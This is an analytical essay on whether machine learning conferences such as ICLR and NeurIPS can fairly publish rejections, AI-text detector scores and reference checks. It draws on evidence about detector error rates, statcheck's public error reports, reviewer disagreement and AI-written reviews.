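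ICLR could run an easier experiment that keeps the publication rule the same for everyone. The submission form could show a random half of authors a prominent reminder that ICLR will publish their names, the paper and its reviews even if it rejects the paper. If ICLR checked all of 60,000 submissions, it could detect a fall in the careless share from 10% to about 9.3%. This would measure the effect of the reminder rather than the rule, and a null result could mean either that authors already knew about the rule or that they didn't care. But a clear improvement would show that some authors take more care when reminded that their names will be public.

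## Can the results of automated checks be published fairly?

A rejection alone gives readers little evidence that an author was careless. The results of automated checks could be more specific, and the chairs of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop raised the possibility of publishing AI-text scores and flags for references that may not exist. A program can check thousands of papers in a day, but some of its results will be wrong, and a public record would attach those errors to the authors' names.

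### What an AI-text score measures

Pangram flags whole windows of text, so a paper's score depends on how long the windows are. When the chairs of the NeurIPS 2026 position-paper track tested this on the track's submissions, 42.7% of papers scored at least 90% with the default windows of 250 to 350 words, but only 12.7% did with windows of about 100 words.

Shorter windows also give the detector less text to judge. The chairs scored ten position papers that ChatGPT had generated, and all ten scored 100% with the default windows. With 100-word windows, three of them fell below 90%, and with 50-word windows the average was 62%. A fully AI-written paper could therefore get a published score of 62%. Readers could also mistake that score for a 62% probability that AI wrote the paper.

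### How often Pangram flags human writing

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that Pangram was the only detector tested that could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy. However, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Jabarian and Imas work, the human-written passages in the study came from blogs, reviews, news articles, novels and résumés, not research papers.

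Later tests also cover academic writing, and mostly use text from before ChatGPT, which people almost certainly wrote. The research group Epoch AI took passages from well-known bloggers, short-story writers and scientists. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used abstracts of papers published from 2013 to 2015. The NeurIPS chairs used papers from a 2022 conference on fairness in computing and counted how many scored 50% or more. *What a Better AI Detector Doesn't Fix* (Requarth) reports a test by researchers in Brussels on master's theses by non-native English writers. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) covers ordinary web pages.

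| Human-written text | Flagged by Pangram | Highest plausible false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 495 passages by established writers | 0 | 0.6% |
| 165 of those passages, by scientists | 0 | 1.8% |
| 306 abstracts of research papers | 0 | 1.0% |
| 159 conference papers | 0 | 1.9% |
| 40 theses by non-native English writers | 0 | 7.2% |
| 20,100 web pages | 2 | 0.03% |

The last column gives the highest true rate at which a result this good would still occur one time in twenty. This calculation assumes that the texts are independent, so its figure for Epoch AI's scientific passages is too low, because only 33 scientists wrote all 165. The tests also used different versions of Pangram. Still, they all suggest that the rate is low for text that people wrote without AI.

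The false positive rate depends heavily on what counts as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) examined applications to an American master's program in public policy. Among essays from before ChatGPT, Pangram labelled at most 0.1% as AI-written in any year. Each applicant submitted at least five essays, so the share of applicants with at least one false flag was higher, at 0.2% to 0.5%. Counting essays labelled "mixed" as well raised that share to 6.3% to 11.9%. A conference that publicly listed every paper with a flagged passage would likewise wrongly flag a larger share of papers than of passages, since each paper contains many passages.

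### Writers whose first language isn't English

Much of the distrust of detectors comes from a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues. As *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts, they ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The detectors flagged the essays less often after an AI had revised them, at 11.6% on average.

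Many early detectors measured how predictable a text's words were, and people writing in a second language tend to choose more predictable words. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 openly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native writers had sent to an editing service before ChatGPT was released. False-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100% across the detectors, and those based only on word predictability did worst. Editing by a native speaker made some detectors more likely to flag a manuscript and others less likely.

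Pangram wasn't among the 13, and it doesn't rely on predictability. About half of the applicants in the admissions study came from institutions outside the United States, yet Pangram's false-positive rate was very low. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) also describes evidence that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native writers. The 2023 result is therefore a poor guide to Pangram today, although 40 theses are too few to rule out a modest bias in long academic texts.

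Other groups could still be at risk. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) mentions anecdotal reports that both people and detectors mistake autistic writers' prose for AI text. Liam Dugan, who studies AI detection at the University of Pennsylvania, told Requarth that most people might never be falsely flagged, while others are flagged disproportionately often because they happen to write like AI.

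### What small error rates do to 60,000 papers

Suppose a conference receives 60,000 papers and 10% of them have the fault a check looks for. If the check catches 80% of those, it correctly flags 4,800 papers and misses 1,200. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 540 of the 54,000 sound papers, so about 10% of all flags are wrong. The table shows how this changes with a lower error rate or a rarer fault.

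| Papers with the fault | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 4,800 | 540 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 4,800 | 108 | 2% |
| 1% | 1% | 480 | 594 | 55% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 480 | 119 | 20% |

A check that works well at a venue with many careless submissions could therefore flag mostly innocent people at a venue with few. If publicity made careless papers rarer, a larger share of the remaining flags would be false.

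False flags may also fall repeatedly on the same people. If the 108 false flags in the second row were spread evenly, each careful paper would have a 1 in 500 chance of getting one. If they all fell on the 5% of careful papers whose style most resembles AI text, each of those papers would have a 1 in 25 chance. Ten rejections are strong evidence against an author when each decision is independent. But a detector that mistakes an author's style for AI text can repeat the error on every paper they write, so ten AI-text flags might be little better as evidence than one.

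### Why a perfect detector wouldn't find careless authors

Suppose a detector made no mistakes, and AI wrote most of the text in 18,000 of the 60,000 papers. If 20% of those papers were careless, compared with 5% of the rest, the detector would flag 14,400 careful papers and pass 2,100 careless ones. These proportions are invented, but publishing the flags would be unfair to many careful authors unless nearly everyone who writes with AI is careless.

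Karr and colleagues asked an AI model to improve the prose of published abstracts. The AI detector Pangram flagged 64% of the polished abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025. Scientists had clearly done the research and written the original text of at least the older papers without a chatbot. When Karr and colleagues ran AI-written abstracts through a "humanizer", a program designed to evade detectors, Pangram flagged fewer than 4% of them. An honest author who polishes a paper with AI can therefore look worse than a dishonest one who hides their AI use.

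The NeurIPS chairs found no flags when they tested lighter uses such as proofreading and copy-editing. The two results are compatible, because Karr and colleagues' instructions allowed the model to rewrite much more. But the chairs tested only ten passages, and ten passages without a flag can't rule out a false-positive rate as high as 26%.

Authors may not even need a humanizer. Epoch AI gave models five passages by a particular author and asked them to write something new in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of the imitations overall and 25% of the scientific ones.

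Requarth reports that Emma Klint, a non-native English writer who uses AI for everything she publishes, told readers that "even a perfect score would answer the wrong question."

### Checking references

A reference to a work that doesn't exist is better evidence of carelessness. A program can check for these by extracting each entry from a paper's bibliography, searching databases of publications for it, and comparing the title, authors and year with the database record. If the databases have no match, the program can search the web. It then flags entries that it can't find or whose details are badly wrong.

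Real references can fail this test too. ICLR reports that its system had a significant false-positive rate. For example, it flagged papers whose non-English titles authors had translated into English. Databases may also lack old books, technical reports and software, and a program can misread a bibliography's layout.

Errors add up because papers cite many sources. If a program wrongly flags one real reference in 200, a paper with 50 references, all real, has about a 22% chance (1 − 0.995⁵⁰) of at least one false flag. Among 54,000 such papers, about 12,000 would be wrongly flagged.

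A person can usually resolve such a flag by looking for the cited work. AI-text flags are much harder to confirm, because detectors don't produce evidence that anyone can look up. In the admissions study, five admissions officers tried to tell 50 AI-written essays from 50 human-written ones. Most had some success, but one gave nearly every essay the same rating. A second reader who checks a flagged paper may therefore only add another guess about its style.

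ICLR relied on people to confirm its reference flags for 2026. Area chairs looked at the flags first, and then the program chairs checked every flagged reference themselves, so at least three people reviewed each flagged paper. Authors could appeal a desk rejection for invented references. ICLR has not published how many of its 779 desk rejections were for this reason.

Additional readers can remove most false flags. Suppose a check produces 540 false flags and each reader wrongly confirms a tenth of them. One reader would leave 54 authors falsely accused. If three readers judged independently and a flag stood only when all three confirmed it, probably no more than one author would be falsely accused. In practice, readers would sometimes make the same mistake, especially if they could see earlier verdicts.

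The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop desk-rejected 59 papers after a single chair had read each flagged one. The chairs didn't report how many papers their two automated screens had flagged, so outsiders can't work out how often the screens were wrong.

### Acting on AI-text scores

ICLR was more cautious about AI-text scores than about references. Under its 2026 policy, it used detectors only to choose papers for closer inspection. ICLR said it would act only if an area chair found concrete evidence of a problem, such as false claims or invented references.

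The NeurIPS position-paper track went further, desk-rejecting 178 of 969 submissions (18.4%). Its rules required people to write the papers and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes, so the chairs could enforce them without showing that anyone had been careless. The chairs scored papers in 100-word windows to avoid exaggerating AI use.

The chairs rejected 77 papers solely for scoring at least 90%. They rejected another 79 with scores of at least 80% because an author had submitted several single-author papers or had another desk rejection. The last 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had denied using AI or not declared it. None of these authors could appeal under normal circumstances.

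Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90%, and their authors could try to prove that they had followed the rules by providing a version history showing the paper before and after AI edited it. They also had to provide an analysis showing that AI hadn't added new substance and that people had checked the final text. The chairs argued that the research community shouldn't have to do the work of distinguishing borderline cases. But this puts the burden on authors who may not have known that they needed to save their drafts.

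One rejected researcher objected that the detector was uncalibrated and could produce false positives. According to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*, the researcher ran Pangram on papers by the track's chairs and got scores of 24% to 69%. All of these are below the 80% threshold for rejecting a paper whose authors had properly declared their AI use. But the highest-scoring paper could have been rejected under the 50% threshold if its authors had declared no AI use.

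The researcher didn't conclude that AI had written the chairs' papers. If people wrote them without AI, the detector was wrong. If AI helped, the scores show that respected researchers can also produce papers with a lot of flagged text. Publishing only a score of 69% beside their names would leave readers to guess which explanation was true.

The clean result on 159 papers from 2022 is good evidence against the claim that Pangram often flags ordinary human writing. It doesn't show how Pangram treats permitted editing, which the chairs tested much less thoroughly. The chairs published only totals, so a wrongly rejected author lost a place at one conference but wasn't publicly identified.

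### Psychology's experiment with public error reports

Psychologists have already seen the results of an automated check published on a large scale. The program, statcheck, reads statistical results in the standard format of psychology papers and recalculates them. Suppose a paper reports "*t*(28) = 2.20, *p* = .01". The *t* value measures the size of an effect relative to random variation, 28 reflects the size of the sample, and *p* is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. For *t*(28) = 2.20, *p* should be about .036, so statcheck would flag an inconsistency.

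In August 2016, Chris Hartgerink, a doctoral student at Tilburg University, began posting statcheck's results on PubPeer, a website where people discuss published papers. Retraction Watch's *Here’s why more than 50,000 psychology studies are about to have PubPeer* reports that the project scanned nearly 700,000 results from more than 50,000 papers. Each paper got a public entry, even if statcheck found nothing wrong, and its authors got an email. Earlier research suggested that about half of psychology papers had at least one inconsistency, and that one in eight had an error that affected a statistical conclusion.

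Some authors were pleased, and Motherboard reported that several shared their clean results on Twitter. Others were annoyed. Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist at Oxford, received an email about a public comment on her paper, then found that it reported no errors. She told Retraction Watch that she could accept a check that was right 99% of the time, but that at 90% accuracy too many people would waste time rechecking their work. She agreed that two results Statcheck flagged in another of her papers needed correcting, although the *p* values themselves seemed accurate.

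Schmidt (2016) raised a more technical objection in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*. Researchers who run many tests often adjust their *p* values to reduce the risk of a chance finding. Statcheck couldn't detect these adjustments, so it could flag a paper that made a necessary adjustment and clear one that omitted it.

The tool's creators had acknowledged this limitation. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* found that only 0.3% of 30,717 papers mentioned "Bonferroni", a common adjustment, and concluded that the effect on its overall estimates was probably small. This is a good defence of an estimate for the whole field, but it doesn't help someone whose correct paper has a public error report. Bonferroni is also only one of several adjustments.

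On October 20, the German Psychological Society complained in *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors* (2016) that authors hadn't been able to verify or comment on the results before publication. It said false reports were hard to remove from PubPeer and the damage to a researcher's reputation was already done. The society wanted authors to see any alleged error first, and PubPeer to remove false positives at once.

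In *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016) replied that they had compared statcheck with manual checks and that no diagnostic tool is perfectly accurate. They valued public discussion partly because their private messages to authors about errors had led to no documented corrections. They added that the PubPeer project was Hartgerink's own and that authors could comment on the reports.

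Hartgerink (2016), in a separate response two days later, said he was rescanning the papers with a newer version of statcheck and would post corrected reports. He expected to correct several errors, including a bug that had made the old version misread a test in 151 of 50,845 papers (0.3%). He also cited a case where authors had used a report to find mistakes in their paper, and one of them called it a "great service".

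Nobody seems to have measured whether the PubPeer reports made psychologists more careful later. The best evidence on statcheck concerns private use. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (2024) compared two journals that adopted the program during peer review with two similar journals that didn't. Across more than 7,000 articles, inconsistencies fell considerably more steeply at the journals that used it. These journals could have errors corrected before publication without exposing anybody. Since 2017, the psychology publisher PsychOpen has similarly asked authors to correct any inconsistencies that statcheck finds in their accepted papers.

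Public criticism may work better once a paper is published. Times Higher Education's *Online exposure ‘leads to higher research paper correction rate’* (2014) reports a study by Paul Brookes of life science papers with questionable data. Journals were about seven times as likely to correct or retract a paper when bloggers had discussed it as when people had raised its problems privately. However, bloggers may have picked the clearest cases, and a rejected submission has no journal version to correct.

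### What a venue could publish

The evidence gives venues little reason to publish individual AI-text scores. Even an accurate score doesn't show whether the authors were careful, and readers may give it too much weight. Requarth describes how Marc Watkins, who teaches writing at the University of Mississippi, used a browser extension for a week that labelled posts by AI content. He knew the labels' limits but still stopped reading the posts and focused on the labels. Venues can still publish totals, as NeurIPS did, to show how common AI text has become without accusing anyone.

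Venues should show unconfirmed reference flags to authors before anyone else. A venue could run the check when authors upload a paper and give them a day to correct or explain the entries. This would resolve, with little effort, many flags caused by translated titles or books missing from the database. But a careless author could replace the invented references and check nothing else, and reviewers would lose a useful warning. On the other hand, authors who submitted invented references despite the warning would have a much weaker excuse.

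References confirmed to be invented are the best candidates for a public record. Confirming them takes less work than reviewing the papers would. Suppose the reference check correctly flags 4,800 papers and wrongly flags 12,000. If three readers each spend ten minutes on every flagged paper, they need 8,400 hours in total. Reviewing the 4,800 faulty papers would take 57,600 hours, at the earlier estimate of twelve hours per paper.

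Each public entry should include the authors' reply and list the invented references, so that readers can check them and distinguish one garbled citation from twenty fabricated ones. The venue should be able to withdraw an entry promptly if it turns out to be wrong. A workshop without enough people to do this can still use the checks privately to choose papers for closer reading, and publish nothing about individual authors.

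## Whom does a public record put off?

ICLR publishes every rejection after review, including rejections of many papers that contain nothing dishonest, so careful authors may stay away. The risk to them depends partly on how often reviewers reject good work. A venue that published only confirmed fabrications would expose few careful authors. Public records may also put off reviewers, who may refuse to write criticism that anyone can read.

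### When two committees judge the same paper

NeurIPS has twice tested whether two committees would make the same decisions about the same papers. In 2014, its program chairs sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were accepted by both.

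The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) found in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed on 203 of them (23%). Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35%, so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by much.

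The chairs later asked the people who had overseen the disputed papers what had happened. In 48% of the answers, they said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. Some disputes were more serious, such as when one committee found an incorrect proof that the other had missed. For 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

Many rejected papers do well later. Cortes and Lawrence searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found 427 of them published elsewhere. The most cited of the rejected papers had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. *Position* (2025), which argues for a conference track devoted to critiques, describes a paper that NeurIPS 2024 rejected and that then won a best paper award at ICLR 2025. The winning paper's senior author said its main contributions had not changed significantly.

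### How many good papers would carry a rejection

The 2021 results allow a rough estimate. Suppose that a share *s* of submissions are good enough for NeurIPS and each has a chance *q* of acceptance, while each of the others has a chance *r*. If the committees judge independently, then

*sq* + (1 − *s*)*r* = 0.227

*sq*² + (1 − *s*)*r*² = 0.112

The first figure is the committees' average acceptance rate, and the second is the share of papers that both accepted. Two equations can't determine three unknowns, so the table shows the results for three values of *r*.

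| Chance of acceptance for a weaker paper (*r*) | Share of papers that are good (*s*) | Chance of rejection for a good paper (1 − *q*) | Good papers as a share of all rejections | Chance of at least one rejection among three good papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46% | 51% | 30% | 88% |
| 5% | 34% | 43% | 19% | 82% |
| 10% | 21% | 30% | 8% | 65% |

Even in the last row, NeurIPS would reject nearly a third of good papers, and an author who submitted three would probably have at least one rejected. Careful authors as a group would fare worse, because many careful papers have results too modest for a selective conference. Reviewers are right to reject those papers, but the rejection isn't evidence of carelessness.

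Some evidence suggests that the problem has grown at ICLR. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, studied the scores reviewers gave before any discussion. They estimate that the correlation between two reviewers' underlying opinions of the same paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. In their simulations of each year's decisions, a paper that would rank in the top tenth if many people reviewed it had a 13% chance of rejection in 2023 and 25% in 2027.

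The simulated conference accepts 32% of papers, and in 2027 it rejects about two in five of the papers that belong in the top 32%. ICLR 2027 had 40,458 papers with public ratings in early November, well below the 60,000 submissions that others had reported. With 40,458 papers, the conference would reject about 5,400 that deserved a place and publish their authors' names.

Most of the deterioration between 2026 and 2027 came from changes to the review process. ICLR replaced a six-level rating scale with a four-level one, and papers had about three reviews each by early November instead of about four. In the simulation, 21% of papers have an average score exactly at the cutoff, so which of them get in is a matter of luck.

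These figures come from a model, and real area chairs can use the discussion to correct a bad review. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used final scores and decisions instead, and estimated that two ICLR committees would disagree about 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend from 2017 to 2025. Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend in final scores. But reviewers who agree after discussion haven't necessarily become more accurate. At NeurIPS 2021, discussion barely raised the correlation between the two committees' average scores, from 0.575 to 0.586.

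The outcome can also depend on one reviewer. About three in ten of the ICLR papers that authors didn't withdraw had a single review well below the others. Arbuzov and colleagues found that ICLR accepted 53% of these papers when the critical reviewer raised the score and 19% when the reviewer didn't. Some of the reviewers who didn't raise their scores presumably had good reasons, but others may not have answered the authors.

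A few unlucky decisions make little difference to the record of a researcher with thirty papers. Cortes and Lawrence warn that counts of papers at top conferences are especially unreliable for early-career researchers, who have had less time for luck to even out. Counts of public rejections are especially unreliable for them for the same reason.

### Reviewers who know about an earlier rejection

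One unlucky rejection can make another more likely. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Prior and Prejudice*, tested this on 133 novice reviewers, mostly master's students, junior doctoral students and recent graduates of five leading American universities. Each reviewed one of 19 machine learning papers as if for ICML. Those who did well could be invited to review for the real conference, so the reviewers had a reason to take the task seriously.

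Every paper had a short checklist on its first page. For a randomly chosen half of the reviewers, it included a line saying that NeurIPS 2019 had rejected the paper. These reviewers scored the papers 0.78 points lower overall on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). They also gave lower marks for quality, clarity and significance. Their marks for originality were also lower, but not by a statistically significant amount.

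A drop of this size could matter for a borderline paper. Stelmakh and colleagues cite figures from ICML 2012, where papers with an average score of 2.67 out of 4 were six times as likely to be accepted as those with 2.33. One of three reviewers giving a point less would produce that gap. The comparison doesn't show that the extra point caused the difference in acceptance, because the higher-scoring papers were probably better.

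The experiment included only novices, and experienced reviewers might pay less attention to another venue's decision. Novices still matter, because about 35% of ICML's reviewers in 2020 were fairly junior people who had volunteered. The participants also didn't discuss the papers with other reviewers or see any earlier reviews. Those reviews could help authors by showing that they had fixed the problems, but they could also do more harm than a bare rejection. Some people told Rao and colleagues that after an open conference rejected a paper, they or a close collaborator had substantially revised it, but the next venue's reviewers copied the old reviews word for word.

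Resubmission bias can lower a careful paper's chance of acceptance by more than a careless paper's. Suppose that reviewers who know about a rejection are a third less likely to accept the paper. A careful paper with a 30% chance at each venue would normally have an 83% chance of getting into at least one of five, and the bias lowers this by 12 percentage points, to 71%. A careless paper with a 5% chance at each venue loses 6 points, falling from 23% to 17%.

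Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that venues could hide a paper's history until reviewers have formed an opinion. A venue can easily do this when the history is in its own files, but if the history is on a public website, a reviewer can find it by searching for the paper's title.

### Which authors stay away

The most direct evidence that publicity puts authors off is still the survey by Rao and colleagues, in which more than a quarter of authors said they sometimes avoid venues like ICLR. But the results don't break this group down by career stage. No study seems to have compared papers that authors withheld from public venues with those they submitted, so nobody knows how many of the withheld papers are careless.

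In their written answers, respondents worried about harm to their reputations and about unfair criticism staying online even after they had revised the paper. In five comments, respondents said that unfair reviews do the most harm to researchers with less prestige, such as junior or non-male researchers. Five comments are too few to show that this concern is common.

Some authors said they normally submit papers they know are weak, to get feedback or to give junior co-authors experience of peer review. Losing these papers might help a venue that is short of reviewers. But someone working alone, unlike a student at a large laboratory who can ask colleagues for comments, may have no other way to get an expert's opinion.

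Even among authors who never avoid open venues, only about 33% favoured releasing every rejected manuscript, compared with 27.1% of all respondents.

NeurIPS lets authors choose whether to publish a rejected paper, and data from the conference suggest that few do. Huang found a copy of OpenReview's public data with reviews for 2,768 papers from NeurIPS 2021. The conference accepted 2,334 of its 9,122 submissions that year. If the copy is complete, authors opted in for about 430 papers, or roughly 6% of those not accepted.

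The other 94% weren't necessarily afraid, since many authors probably ignored the offer because accepting it took effort and brought little benefit. But the 94% must include careful authors too. Good papers make up 19% to 30% of rejections in the first two rows of the table above, so most of their authors must have kept the rejection private. An employer therefore shouldn't treat a private rejection as a sign that the author has something to hide.

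Authors also overestimate their chances. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that in a survey at NeurIPS 2021, the median author put a paper's chance of acceptance at about 70%, when the conference accepted about 26%. The careful student in the earlier model, whose real chance is 30%, stays away when rejections are public but would submit if they thought the chance was 70%. Publicity may therefore put off fewer people than the model predicts, and those it does put off may be the most realistic about their work.

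There is even less evidence about authors outside rich institutions. They have more reason to fear publicity, because they lack a well-known employer whose name could reassure readers who see a rejection. But ICLR attracts many authors who are new to the field, so its naming rule doesn't put all of them off.

eLife can't settle the question either. An author who stopped submitting after it adopted its new model might have objected to public reviews, or might have needed a journal with an impact factor. The second reason would weigh most on people whose institutions use impact factors to decide whom to hire.

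### What newcomers gain from public reviews

Public reviews also help the people whom a public record might put off. About 70% of the doctoral students in the survey by Rao and colleagues said public reviews had helped them learn to write reviews, compared with about 40% of professors. In *Survey on open peer review*, which covered many fields, a young researcher in earth science said that open reports had shown what reviewers may reasonably ask for and how detailed a review should be.

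Students in established groups can learn which faults lead to rejection by asking colleagues for their old reviews, but students elsewhere often can't. Reviews of rejected papers are particularly useful to them, because reviews of accepted papers show less about those faults. Beginners might also be less discouraged if they could see how often well-known researchers have papers rejected.

A public record can also expose unfair decisions. Authors who complain about a bad private review are asking others to take their word for it, whereas anyone can compare a public review with the paper. The public knows about the best paper that NeurIPS rejected only because its senior author mentioned it. In the same survey, 56.6% of respondents thought that open policies make decisions fairer, and only about 8% thought they make decisions less fair.

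Most of these benefits, however, don't require authors' names. A student can learn as much from a rejected paper at TMLR, whose authors may stay anonymous, as from one at ICLR. Authors who believe that reviewers treated them unfairly can reveal their own names. Newcomers do need names to see that famous researchers also get rejected, but those researchers could volunteer theirs. A venue can therefore help newcomers by publishing reviews without naming everyone it rejects. The main reason to add names is to hold authors accountable.

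### Publishing a review and naming its writer

Reviewers face a similar choice. ICLR publishes reviews but not reviewers' names, so a reviewer whose criticism is wrong is not publicly embarrassed. Medical journals have tested what happens when reviewers sign their reviews.

In a 1999 trial at the BMJ, a leading British medical journal, editors chose two reviewers for each of 125 manuscripts and randomly decided whether to reveal each reviewer's name to the authors (described in the systematic review *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*). Revealing names made no significant difference to the quality of the reviews, according to *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers*.

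A trial at the British Journal of Psychiatry had a more favourable result, with signed reviews scoring 5.5% higher for quality than unsigned ones. Signed reviews were also more courteous, took longer to write and were more likely to recommend publication. But the journal first asked reviewers whether they would sign, and 77 of 322 refused. The comparison covers only those who agreed, so it can't show how reviewers would behave if signing were compulsory.

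The extra recommendations for publication may mean that reviewers who sign are fairer, or that they are reluctant to criticise authors who will know their names. If they are only being polite, their reviews will be less useful to a reader who wants to know whether an author was careless.

The BMJ later tested publication as well. *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010) describes a randomised trial of 558 manuscripts. Reviewers already signed the reports they sent to authors, and the journal told a random group that their signed reports might also appear on its website. According to EASE's *Open peer review* (2011), the prospect of publication had no important effect on quality, but may have made fewer people willing to review and made reviews take longer to write. The BMJ decided that the ethical case for openness outweighed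 these drawbacks, but a conference that already struggles to find reviewers might decide differently.

Publishing reviews without names seems to cause fewer problems. In *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior*, Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues (2019) studied five Elsevier journals that began to publish their reviews and let reviewers decide whether to sign them. The data cover 9,220 submissions and 18,525 reviews from 2010 to 2017.

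Bravo and colleagues found that publishing reviews had no significant effect on willingness to review, once they allowed for an existing downward trend. Reviewers accepted 43.6% of invitations before the change and 30.9% after it, but acceptance rates had already been falling, and they also fell at similar journals that kept reviews private. Publishing reviews also didn't significantly change how long reviews took or how often reviewers recommended rejection. Reviewers without a doctorate or professorship, who were probably younger or worked outside universities, became somewhat more willing to review.

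Only 8.1% of reviewers agreed to be named, and they recommended acceptance more often than the rest. Reviewers chose whether to be named after writing their reviews, so the likely explanation is that people are more willing to sign favorable reviews. The Alignment Journal plans a rule that fits this pattern, under which it would normally name the reviewers of accepted papers but not those of rejected ones.

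The Elsevier result may not fully apply to ICLR, because the five journals published reviews only of articles they accepted. If a reviewer recommended rejection and the editor agreed, the review was never published. At ICLR, the harshest reviews stay online next to the names of the papers' authors.

About a third of the machine learning reviewers whom Rao and colleagues surveyed feared that someone could identify them from a public review, and senior reviewers were no less worried than junior ones. Most said that openness doesn't change how critical they are, while about 12% said it makes them more critical and 6% less. But among those most afraid of being identified, 26% said it makes them less critical and 17% more.

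Some reviewers said they soften public criticism because they don't want to hurt the authors' chances elsewhere. This weakens the case for using a public record to judge who is careless. Kind reviewers will be more tempted to leave out their most serious criticisms when a bad review could do a student more harm.

Rao and colleagues also used an AI model to compare reviews of accepted papers at ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. It rated 87.6% of the factual statements in ICLR's reviews as correct, compared with 81.1% at NeurIPS. ICLR's reviews also covered slightly more of each paper's claims. Openness might have made reviewers more careful, but ICLR also had a much longer discussion period, which gave authors more time to fix problems and say so. When they did, the model counted the reviewer's complaint as correct.

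### AI-written reviews

Publishing reviews hasn't ensured that a person writes them. Pangram classed 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated, and Plagiarism Today reports that over half, including those, showed some sign of AI use. False positives can't explain much of this. When Pangram ran the same test on more than 10,000 reviews from the 2022 conference, before ChatGPT, it classed none as fully AI-generated and only 12 as edited by AI.

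About 39% of the people Rao and colleagues surveyed thought that open policies deter reviewers from submitting reviews written entirely by AI, while 11% thought they encourage it. The share of such reviews at ICLR 2026 can't show which group is right, because it might have been even higher if the reviews had been private. But since ICLR doesn't name reviewers, those who pasted in a chatbot's answer risked little damage to their reputations. Reviewers also had only two weeks to review five papers each, according to Plagiarism Today, which reports that ICLR's senior program chair acknowledged that the workload might have pushed some towards AI.

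ICLR dealt with the problem privately. It ran two detectors on every review and told the area chair when both classed a review as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs treated this as one sign of a low-quality review. ICLR says it will remove reviewers from the pool if area chairs repeatedly flag their work as poor. This gives reviewers a reason to take care without exposing them to angry authors or publishing a detector's mistakes.

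Authors at ICLR have no such protection. An author's name may appear permanently beside criticism that a chatbot wrote and nobody checked, while the reviewer who submitted it stays anonymous. AI-generated reviews tend to be lenient, so this may not lead to many extra rejections. It is still hard to defend a system that publicly shames authors for careless use of AI but lets reviewers use it carelessly in secret.

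### What happened when reviewers' names leaked

Naming reviewers would remove that asymmetry, but ICLR's experience shows that it can go badly. On November 27, 2025, the organisers learned of the OpenReview flaw that had exposed everyone's names. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but by then someone had collected the details of more than 10,000 papers, and the data were circulating online. The next morning, the organisers found that one user had posted public comments on 600 papers, naming their reviewers.

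ICLR found that people who were neither authors nor reviewers of the papers had harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. It also received reports that people might have known about the flaw since November 11, early in the discussion period. ICLR later said that reviewers had felt pressured to change their scores. It banned the person who spread the names. It also banned members of its own community who had taken part, and it rejected their papers.

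The leak was especially damaging because it came while reviewers could still change their scores. If a venue named reviewers after the decision, nobody would have a reason to bribe them. Authors could still retaliate later, for example when they review the reviewer's own paper or sit on a hiring committee. A doctoral student who criticised a famous professor's work would have the most to fear.

Publishing reviews also makes any future leak of reviewers' names more harmful, because anyone with the list can match the names to the published reviews, including years-old ones by people who were promised anonymity. If the venue had kept its reviews private, the list would reveal only who reviewed which paper.

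## Does requiring authors to disclose AI use reward honesty?

Venues can't use a detector to find out whether authors checked an AI system's output, but the authors know. Many venues therefore require an AI-use statement, in which authors describe how they used AI. Whether this requirement encourages honesty depends on what happens to authors who answer truthfully, compared with those who leave things out.

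### What venues ask for

For its 2026 conference, ICLR told authors to disclose any use of an LLM, both in the paper and on the submission form. But it said it would desk-reject papers for not disclosing LLM use only if the use was extensive and ICLR had concrete evidence of a problem.

For 2027, ICLR requires every paper to contain a statement on LLM use. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose using LLMs for tasks that include forming hypotheses, writing proofs, implementing methods, interpreting results and translating. It only recommends disclosure for other tasks, such as drafting parts of the paper or making it easier to read. In machine learning, "implement methods" on the first list and "create or edit software code" on the second are often the same activity, so it can be hard to tell whether disclosure is required.

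STOC is less strict. According to its *Explaining the New Policies*, it expects authors to disclose their AI use fully, and it suggests, but does not require, an "AI methodology" paragraph in every paper, including those written without AI. Reviewers will also describe their own AI use.

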